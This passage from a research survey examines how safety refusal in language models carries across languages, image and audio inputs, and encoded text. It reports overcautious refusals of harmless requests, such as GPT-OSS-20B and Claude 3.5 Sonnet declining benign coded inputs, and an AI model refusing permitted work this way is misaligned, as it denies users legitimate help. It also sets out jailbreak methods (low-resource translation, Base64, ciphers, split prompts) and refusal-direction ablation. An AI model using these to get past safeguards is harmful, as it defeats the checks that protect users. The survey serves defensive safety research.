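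Pan and colleagues also compared commercial models by modality. They first checked whether a model could describe each input, then counted harmful answers only among the inputs it had understood. This keeps a model from being counted as safe just because it did not understand a request.

| Model | One modality | Text with one other modality | Sound and visuals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
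| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |

All four models, which predate Gemini 4, were less safe when inputs combined modalities. Gemini 3 Pro did considerably worse on mixed inputs than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models don't necessarily close this gap. The table doesn't show why. Google's safety training may have included too few mixed examples, or the model may have more trouble recognizing harm when several inputs contribute to it.

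### How far safety training carries over

If safety learned in one channel carried over to the others, developers would not need training examples for every combination of channels. They already rely on this carryover to some extent. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* notes that unsafe multimodal data is much harder to collect than unsafe text, so multimodal models typically get their safety from the text model inside them.

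Experiments on carrying safety from text to images have given conflicting results. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety dataset. The model stopped answering plain harmful text requests, but its behaviour on harmful images improved only modestly. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used text-only data on the same model and reported strong protection on images. Their method, unlearning, minimizes

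−0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + L(change on ordinary requests).

For the first two terms, L is high when the model assigns a low probability to an answer. The minus sign therefore makes harmful answers less likely, the second term makes refusals more likely, and the third keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were before.

| Study | Training | Test | Attack success rate, before and after |
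|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Fine-tuning on text only | Harmful images | 72.6% → 56.6% |
| Zong and colleagues | Fine-tuning on text only | Pictures of harmful text | 90.4% → 87.0% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Unlearning on text only | Attacks combining image and text | 75.7% → 7.5% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Unlearning on pictures of harmful text | Same | 75.7% → 28.5% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Fine-tuning on pictures of harmful text | Same | 75.7% → 61.1% |
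| Chakraborty and colleagues | Fine-tuning on varied image attacks | Same | 75.7% → 7.9% |

The two studies used different tests and judged answers differently, so only comparisons within each study are reliable. Their results probably conflict partly because they used different training methods. Unlearning penalizes the harmful answer, which is text whether the request was words or a picture. On the same picture dataset, unlearning reduced attacks far more than fine-tuning did. But neither study compared the two methods on the same text-only data, which would test this explanation directly.

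Training on pictures of harmful text, a small and uniform set, protected the model much less than training on varied image attacks, which did about as well as text-only unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including images. Text-only unlearning took about 2.2 hours of training, compared with roughly 14. It left accuracy on questions about pictures unchanged, but the reward-model score for the model's ordinary text answers dropped from 0.49 to 0.31. Because text-only unlearning works by suppressing harmful text, there is less reason to expect it to protect a model that answers with speech or images.

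Safety training carries over best between languages that are high-resource or related. Li and colleagues, cited by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, found that preference training on English alone reduced toxic text in other languages. *CREST* (2025) trained a guard model, which only judges whether text is harmful, on Hindi. The model scored 83.91 out of 100 on Assamese, a related language, compared with 84.65 for a version trained on Assamese. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, however, fine-tuning on one high-resource language helped only other high-resource languages, and fine-tuning on one low-resource language helped neither group.

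Two methods use English safety data to make models safer in other channels, and both depend on the model using some of the same internal components for safety across channels. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tuned a model for safety in English, then swapped or blended layers from it into models tuned for low-resource languages. Without further training, the resulting models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well on general tests. *One Anchor for All* (2026) updated only the neurons that seem to serve safety across languages and modalities, and reports improvements in languages and image tests left out of the training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives a reason for caution, with correlational evidence that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the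 model's representation of safety in English.

Anthropic has found a similar limit in how well safety training carries over to new situations, rather than new channels. Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team has written that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Teaching the reasons behind good behaviour seems to help. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. If the same holds across channels, training a model to explain why a request is dangerous might carry over to Swahili or speech better than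 training it on stock refusals. Explanations might also help a model stay useful, since Deng and colleagues blamed short refusals for their model's loss of usefulness.

### Harms that depend on the channel

Some harms have no equivalent in plain text. The question "Who is this?" is harmless on its own, but not when it comes with a photograph of a stranger or a recording of someone's voice. A request to read a sentence aloud becomes a problem if the model has to imitate a particular person. Text-only training can teach a model not to identify private individuals, but the model also has to apply that rule to actual faces and voices, which text doesn't contain.

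However, developers may not need channel data for every such harm. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on 500 VLGuard images after removing everything related to privacy, and the model still stopped answering the harmful privacy images in the test set. Training on other kinds of harmful images was apparently enough for it to refuse a new kind.

Some harms are also specific to particular languages. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each one as global or local. People anywhere would recognize a global harm, while recognizing a local one requires knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not receive an education. To understand the harm, a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine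 education system has left out. About a third of the 7,419 prompts in the collection, Aya Red-teaming, are local. Translating an English dataset would miss most harms of this kind.

Aakanksha and colleagues used 100 of these prompts per language as seeds, had a language model produce variations, and mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the mixture in six languages, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Harmful answers to the original prompts fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased. The model's general answers also improved.

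They then varied which harms the safety examples covered. The figures below are the shares of harmful answers after both stages of training.

| Safety examples used | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms alone removed 59.3% of the original model's harmful answers to local prompts, so training on general harms carries over to unfamiliar cultural cases. Training on local harms alone worked better on both global and local prompts, a surprising result for which Aakanksha and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the differences were smaller, and a mixture of global and local examples did slightly better on local prompts than local examples alone.

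These experiments used GPT-4 to judge the answers, and it may have missed some of the local harm. Native speakers rated a sample of answers from the model after both stages of training and found 30.5% harmful, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4. For the original model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. Both showed a large improvement, but a developer relying on GPT-4's ratings would have put the trained model's rate of harmful answers at about half of what native speakers found.

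## Refusal across languages

Machine translation made it simple to test whether refusal learned mostly in English works in other languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. For 79% of the requests, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with 11% for four high-resource ones. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of the replies were neither answers nor refusals. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English.

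That version of GPT-4 is long out of date. Later studies used open models, which let researchers examine the activations as well as the answers.

### Compliance in 14 languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful and harmless English requests machine-translated into 13 other languages. The researchers gave three small open models 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the answers into English, and used the guard model WildGuard to label each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows the share of requests that the models did not refuse in seven of the 14 languages.

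| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

In all three models, compliance in Yoruba differs greatly from that in the other languages. Among the others, the amount of available text is a poor predictor of how often a model complies. Llama complied two and a half times as often in Japanese as in Thai, although the web contains much more Japanese.

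The exact figures depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B on Yoruba requests from an extended version of PolyRefuse, but used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They found that the model failed to refuse 33.4% of the requests, compared with 56.6% in the other test. GPT-4o-mini tended to label answers as refusals when human readers did not, which may explain part of the difference. Both figures are far above the model's rate in English.

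### Newer models and more languages

The safety gap between high-resource and low-resource languages has nearly closed in the strongest recent models, at least for languages with tens of millions of speakers. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models and compared Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with four high-resource languages. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were marginally safer in the low-resource languages, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro was less safe in them by 2.8 points, Mistral Large 3 by 8.8, and Llama 3.1 8B by 17.4. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so some developers may have trained on it.

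Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model at one setting for how randomly it picks words. English was the least safe language for 22 of them, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed that it had failed to understand the request, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference.

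Zhang and colleagues also repeated every request ten times at each setting. Models were less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. Testing each request only once can therefore miss requests that the model would answer on a second try.

Tests with more languages still find large gaps in some open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered more in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), and Qwen3.5 27B stayed below 1% throughout. GPT-OSS-20B also stayed below 1%, but it refused 31.8% of harmless requests that had the same sentence structure as the harmful ones. Human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked,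 so the true over-refusal rate is probably lower.

Small models still respond less safely in African languages than in English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) wrote requests set in local situations, translated them into ten African languages, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score the safety of each model's responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, though a judge from the same family may favour it. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Developers who build on small open models therefore still face a safety gap between languages, which the largest companies have mostly closed for widely spoken ones.

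### Computing and testing the refusal direction

If refusal depends on the same internal direction in every language, one safeguard could in principle strengthen it everywhere. For a language ℓ, the refusal direction is a difference in means:

r(ℓ) = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests.

h(x) is the activation for request x at one layer and at one token near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language. Of the harmful requests, they kept only those the model was inclined to refuse, as measured by a refusal score. The score is log p − log(1 − p), where p is the total probability that the answer begins with a typical refusal word such as "Sorry". It is about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about −2.2 when p is 0.1.

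The researchers then used steering to check that refusal depends on this direction. When they weakened the English direction, models complied more often in all the languages tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect. Weakening any one of them raised compliance to around 90% or more in languages where the models normally refuse. To strengthen refusal, they added the direction at a single layer:

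h′ = h + αr,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the push. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, compliance fell from 58% to 28%.

These results are good evidence that the languages share a refusal mechanism, but weaker evidence for a usable defence, because the test contained only harmful requests. The same push can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

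### Parallel directions with weak separation

A refusal direction from one language works in another because the two languages' refusal directions are nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues found high cosine similarity between the refusal directions of different languages, peaking around layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in languages other than English.

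A made-up example with two coordinates shows how both can be true. Suppose harmless English requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones (3, 1), so the English direction is (2, 0). Harmless Yoruba requests average (1, 4) and harmful ones (1.8, 4), so the Yoruba direction is (0.8, 0). The directions are parallel, but the Yoruba one is shorter. If the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.5, it refuses the average harmful request in English but answers the one in Yoruba. Adding half of the English direction moves the harmful Yoruba request to 2.8, past the threshold, and the harmless one only to 2.0. Adding the full direction moves the harmless request to 3.0, so the model refuses both.

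Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, a is the average distance to other requests of the same kind, and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. The request's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so a request with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.25. The overall score is the average over all requests. A score near 1 means the two kinds form tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap.

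In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation score was 0.496 for English, 0.218 for German, 0.227 for Chinese and 0.317 for Yoruba. Wang and colleagues regard weak separation as a key reason refusal fails outside English. These scores don't fit that explanation well, since Llama refused nearly all harmful requests in German, which had the lowest score, and few in Yoruba, which had the second highest. The researchers point out that the harmful Yoruba requests formed a compact cluster, which raises the score even when that cluster lies close to the harmless one.

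A request's position along the direction seems more informative. Aziz and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages. In all three models, harmful requests in low-resource languages were less far along it than those in high-resource languages. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen2.5 7B at increasing strengths, refusal peaked at a higher strength in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. This matches the made-up example, where the harm signal points the right way but is too small.

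### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
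| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

In this model, unlike in Llama, the separation score roughly tracks compliance. Belarusian did much better than Yoruba, although it has far fewer native speakers (about 5 million, compared with 47 million). Belarusian's similarity to Russian may help, because a model can apply some of what it learns in one language to a closely related one.

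The English direction more than halved compliance in Tajik and Bashkir, but the model still answered about two in five harmful requests. Ivanova also found that only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. At layer 30, where the study measured the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, and the two were most similar around layers 35 to 40. A safeguard attached to one fixed layer could therefore miss a signal that appears later in some languages.

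Ivanova then tested how well each language's direction controls refusal in the others by weakening it and measuring the rise in compliance. Raw rates are misleading here because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova therefore calculated a normalized effect:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before).

This is the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared. When Ivanova weakened the Tajik direction, compliance in Bashkir was 88.6%, which looks like a strong effect. But it had been 87.9% to begin with, so

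Δ = (0.886 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.007 / 0.121 ≈ 0.06.

Weakening the English direction instead raised compliance in Bashkir to 97.7%, for a Δ of about 0.81. The two raw compliance rates are only nine points apart, but weakening the English direction removed most of the remaining refusals, while weakening the Tajik direction removed almost none.

Weakening the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which by the same formula gives a Δ of 0.63. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. It fits Bashkir better. Weakening the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir to 72.2%, so the direction probably captured something other than refusal. The model refused only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir, which left few refusals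 from which to compute a direction.

The study covers one model and uses machine-translated requests. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, and this check is least reliable for Bashkir. A poor translation can make a request less harmful or hard to understand, and either would weaken the measured separation.

### Literal and localized requests in four African languages

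For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful English questions. They then rewrote each literal translation as someone from the community might phrase it, with local references and idioms but the same harmful intent. Having both versions lets researchers separate the effect of the language from the effect of cultural context.

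The researchers computed a direction for each language and measured how much of the English refusal direction it retained:

retained share = r(English) · r(ℓ) / r(English) · r(English).

In the made-up example, Yoruba retains (2 × 0.8) / (2 × 2), or 40%. A negative share means harmful requests lie, on average, slightly toward the harmless side. The table gives the share at layer 16 for literal translations, then for localized versions.

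| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |

Literal translation alone removed almost all of the English signal. Localizing the requests weakened it slightly more in Hausa and Twi but had no consistent effect in Amharic or Swahili. The one clear exception to this loss was Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

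Behavioural tests also suggest that cultural context matters less than language. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in their translated requests with local groups, events or institutions. Olmo 3.1 answered 11.9% of these localized requests, compared with 13.7% of the ordinary translations. The small model Apertus 8B answered 12.2% of the localized requests, compared with 10.1% of the ordinary translations. Localized requests exposed some failures that translations missed, so a thorough test needs both.

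The retained shares are hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who could tell harmful from harmless requests well above chance in every low-resource language they tested, including Amharic and Swahili. A small positive share would be compatible with those results, since harmful Yoruba requests at 1.8 and harmless ones at 1.0, as in the made-up example, are easy to sort if neither group varies much. But a negative share is not compatible with them. Both studies examined Qwen2.5 at almost the same layer, so the most likely causes of the conflict are that they used different sets of requests and that one computed the direction from ten languages and the other from English alone.

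The African-language study also estimated the probability that a model would begin a standard refusal, which averaged 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localized ones across languages and models. These figures probably understate refusal because they include only a list of stock phrases, not refusals in other words or in an unexpected language. The evidence linking the missing signal to the missing refusals is also only correlational.

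### Where refusal breaks down

Each of the three steps to refusal fails somewhere, and the balance shifts with how well a model knows the language.

Failures of understanding are common in small models and low-resource languages. Azime and colleagues found that many answers in African languages gave no harmful help only because they were garbled, incomplete or off the point, which they call "incidental non-assistance". Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in African languages and 74.1 in English. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models refused harmless requests about as often in African languages as in English, but gave more off-target or incoherent replies in African languages.

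Failures to register harm are also concentrated in low-resource languages. In Balani and Panda's test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, the separation score fell by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones, and a second model showed nearly the same pattern. Translation quality can't fully explain this, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, yet the separation score fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

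Splitting words into many tokens does not fully account for the loss either. Qwen2.5 needs slightly more tokens per word for Hindi than for Amharic, but the score fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic.

The best evidence about the last step, acting on the harm signal, comes from an attempt to repair it. Aziz and colleagues calibrated a probe with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. They added the harmfulness direction when the probe flagged a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. Average refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Since the model's other knowledge of the language stayed the same, many of the original failures must have come from a harm signal that was present but too weak to cause refusal.

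The probe had missed the harm in 94% of Gemma's remaining failures. In 68% of Qwen's, the probe had detected the harm, but the model still answered after the researchers added the direction. A better probe would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 31.1% to 74.3% in Khmer but only from 4.4% to 32.2% in Amharic, the language where Balani and Panda found the weakest harm signal.

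These studies suggest that a model that handles a language fairly well usually has an internal signal of harm, but one too weak for it to refuse reliably. In languages such as Amharic and Bashkir, much of the signal seems to be missing. Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda disagree partly about where to draw the line between a weak signal and a missing one, since a weak signal can be enough to sort obvious cases and still fail on requests that merely sound dangerous.

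### What each design could repair

A shared-representation defence suits languages in the first group. It needs a few dozen labelled examples to adjust its threshold, whereas safety training would need hundreds or thousands of requests with good answers. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes a version for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa that uses only the English refusal direction and requires no retraining.

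Adding the English refusal direction can make a model refuse in Hausa even if harmful Hausa requests barely activate that direction. But if the model doesn't distinguish harmful Hausa requests from harmless ones internally, the safeguard can only make it refuse more of both. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused harmful requests in Yoruba only slightly more often than harmless ones (43.5% versus 39.8%). Their method raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 87.2%, but also raised the rate for harmless ones to 48.6%.

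The remaining option is to train the model in the language itself. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that preference training in English alone did not make models safe across 12 European languages, while multilingual data improved safety without harming general performance. Training can also improve the model's understanding of the language, which a safeguard on existing activations cannot do. When Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on requests and answers in African languages, proper refusals replaced garbled replies.

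A safeguard that uses English as its reference also depends on the model refusing best in English. Most of the small open models in these studies refuse best in English, but Grok and Llama 3.3 70B do not. Making such models treat requests in other languages more like requests in English could make them less safe.

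## Encoded text, and converting inputs to plain text first

Encoded text is the hardest case for a safeguard on shared representations. A model can learn Yoruba words from even a small amount of ordinary text because their meanings are fixed, but Base64 has no fixed words to learn. It turns every three characters into four others, so a word's encoding depends on its position. "cat" becomes "Y2F0", but "a cat" becomes "YSBjYXQ=", where the first half encodes "a c" and the second half encodes "at". A Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is more regular. At a shift of three, "cat" always becomes "fdw", but the tokenizer still cuts the result into fragments that have little to do with the original words. Until the model has decoded the text, its activations contain no request for a safeguard to judge, which would explain the low U-Scores that Verma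 and colleagues found for artificial codes.

### Where decoding happens

A model may decode an encoded request internally while it reads the prompt, in written reasoning before it answers, or only as it writes the answer. Zhao and colleagues found the signals for harm and refusal near the end of the prompt. A safeguard that reads activations there can work only if the model has decoded the request by that point.

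*ALICE* (2025) describes a small network that solves substitution ciphers, in which each letter stands for another. Its early layers mostly handled letters, and word-like structures formed only in the later ones. If chatbots decode ciphers in the same order, the harm signal for a ciphered request would appear in a later layer than for a plain one, possibly after the layer that a safeguard reads. But this network only solves ciphers, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

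There is better evidence that the harm signal can carry over from plain text to encoded text, but only if the model can decode it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, applied a probe trained to detect harm in plain text to text in five ciphers. When the model, Llama 3.1 8B, could not read the ciphers, the probe scored about 60%, where 50% is guessing. After they fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probe scored up to 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

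*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reported a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. It fine-tuned the larger Llama 3.1 70B to use ciphers and found that a probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harm in enciphered text. Adding a single family of ciphers to the training data made the probe much better, including on ciphers it had not seen. This probe read one layer at the last token, while He and colleagues combined all layers and many tokens. The harm signal may therefore appear in a different place for a decoded request than for a plain one, so a safeguard that reads a single point could miss it.

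Models that reason in writing can decode a request as they reason. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the company's o-series models written safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, a user asked for illegal advice in encrypted text. The model decoded the message in its reasoning, compared it with the rules and refused. Once the request is in plain English, the model can apply the refusal behaviour it learned in English. Wei and colleagues had already inferred from their tests of GPT-4 that the text a model has decoded so far influences whether it refuses.

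One successful example doesn't show how often this works. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often remain strongly biased toward their initial decision, even when parts of their written reasoning look like deliberation. If that also holds for encoded requests, a model could lean toward answering before it has decoded the request, and still answer afterward.

A check on the prompt alone can miss a harmful request whose meaning becomes clear only in the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that harmful requests split into fragments across a long prompt often became detectable only after the model had begun to respond and reassemble them.

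### Guard models and unreadable text

Many developers also use a guard model, which has to read the encoded text too. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings. On genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than two requests in 100. The researchers wanted to know whether the guards had failed to decode the requests or had decoded them and let them through. The difference matters because more safety training could fix only the second problem.

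They trained a probe on each guard's activations for plain text and applied it to the encoded versions. The probe seemed to find harmful content in 17 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, but it was probably relying on surface features. For one Caesar cipher, Llama Guard appeared to represent the harm in 77% of the requests while blocking none of them, yet the model on which Llama Guard is based could not decode that cipher at all. One such surface feature is length, which differed between the harmful and harmless requests both before and after encoding. The probe could also recognize particular requests from its training data.

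After Zhang and colleagues controlled for these problems, only three encodings remained for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. All were light disguises, such as invisible characters between the letters. Both guards blocked most requests disguised this way, but in seven or eight cases out of 100 they represented the harm and still let the request through. It remains unknown whether the guards decoded anything written in a genuine cipher.

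These false positives are a reason to distrust claims that a model "secretly understands" a cipher when a probe is the only evidence. The result from He and colleagues is more convincing because their probe scored close to chance before the model learned the ciphers. A probe that relied on length or other surface features should have scored well from the start.

Stronger monitors catch more harmful encoded text, but it isn't always clear why. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, OpenAI's moderation filter caught at most 0.2% of the harmful text in each of seven ciphers. A Claude Sonnet model caught all of it in the five ciphers that replace letters with other symbols, and 45.8% and 80.7% in the two that hide a message in ordinary-looking verse. The researchers had told Claude to reject encrypted messages, so it may have earned the perfect scores by noticing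 that the text was in code, without understanding it.

Programmers often have good reasons to send base64, so rejecting everything that looks encoded would be simple but would block legitimate requests. Some models have been too quick to refuse such inputs. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests that arrived as coded or fragmented images.

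### What encoding costs the attacker

Encoding can get a harmful request past a safeguard but also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

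Guessing yields about 25%, so the loss is larger than the raw scores suggest. Claude normally scores 49.2 points above guessing. Under one attack it scored only 7.3 points above, or about 15% of its original advantage, and under the other it scored 24 points above, or about 49%. Both attacks combined several kinds of disguise, so these figures don't measure the loss from decoding alone. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the large difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

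Newer models lose less performance when they work with simple encodings. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could decode only methods common in their pretraining data. They failed even on the Bacon cipher, a simple code that is rare in that data and multiplies the number of tokens by about eight. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude models recovered 86 of 87 base64 messages, and GPT and Gemini models recovered all 87. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that, after fine-tuning on a cipher, larger models lost less of their reasoning ability when they used it. But recovering a message is much easier than solving a science problem in code, so encoding may still reduce performance on hard questions.

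The same skill can help the defender, because a model that reads base64 easily can also recognize a harmful request in it. Which side gains more depends largely on whether the safety check comes after the decoding. A small guard model in front of a much stronger chatbot may miss harmful requests written in codes that only the chatbot understands. Fairoze and colleagues, whose theoretical work Zhang and colleagues cite, start from a proof that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. They then built prompts that got past four commercial systems and 14 open guard models. These results support the argument of Wei and colleagues that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they guard.

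### Decoding and translating first

A third design converts every input to plain text before the safety check. The shared representation is then text that people can read, rather than the model's activations. Developers don't need safety examples in every channel or activations that are well aligned across channels, but they need a reliable converter for each channel.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a system around Llama Guard 3. It first tries to decode the input as base64. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the input is in Zulu, and if so, Google's translation service translates it into English. Otherwise, the system tries each possible Caesar shift until the detector recognizes English. Llama Guard then judges the result. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 examples of attacks. The table shows the share of harmful requests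 each version caught.

| Form of the request | Llama Guard alone | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Some of this improvement must have come from the fine-tuning. The original Llama Guard caught only 81.64% of the same requests in plain English, so perfect decoding alone should not have raised its base64 score to almost 99%. Yang and colleagues tested decoding and fine-tuning separately on ten kinds of attack. Without either, Llama Guard caught 57.65% of the requests. Decoding alone raised this to 76.23%, fine-tuning alone to 92.31%, and both together to 94.05%.

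Only three of the ten attacks used an encoding or another language. If decoding had no effect on the other seven, its overall gain of 18.58 points averages about 62 points on those three (18.58 × 10 / 3 ≈ 62). Decoding alone therefore seems to work well on the attacks it applies to. Fine-tuning did better overall, but its training examples came from the same ten kinds of attack as the test.

The fine-tuned guard may also have learned to flag encoded text whether or not it is harmful. All 940 of its training examples were harmful, and the harmless test prompts were ordinary, unencoded instructions. A guard that flagged all base64 would have done well on this test, even though it would block harmless files and code. Decoding the input first makes this shortcut less likely because the guard classifies the decoded text. A fair test would include harmless messages in every encoding.

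The decoding steps added 37.7 milliseconds to a check that otherwise took 333, an increase of about 11%. Nearly all of the added time came from trying the Caesar shifts. These figures are medians, and most test prompts were not in Zulu, so the figures probably leave out most of the delay from calling a translation service.

DecipherGuard's larger limitation is that it recognizes only three forms. A Caesar cipher has 25 possible shifts, few enough to try them all. A cipher that can rearrange the whole alphabet has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so solving one requires a program that uses the patterns of English, such as the network in *ALICE*. Like channel training, a fixed set of decoders cannot cover codes that don't exist yet, although adding a decoder may take less work than collecting new safety examples.

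### Rewriting the request in plain English

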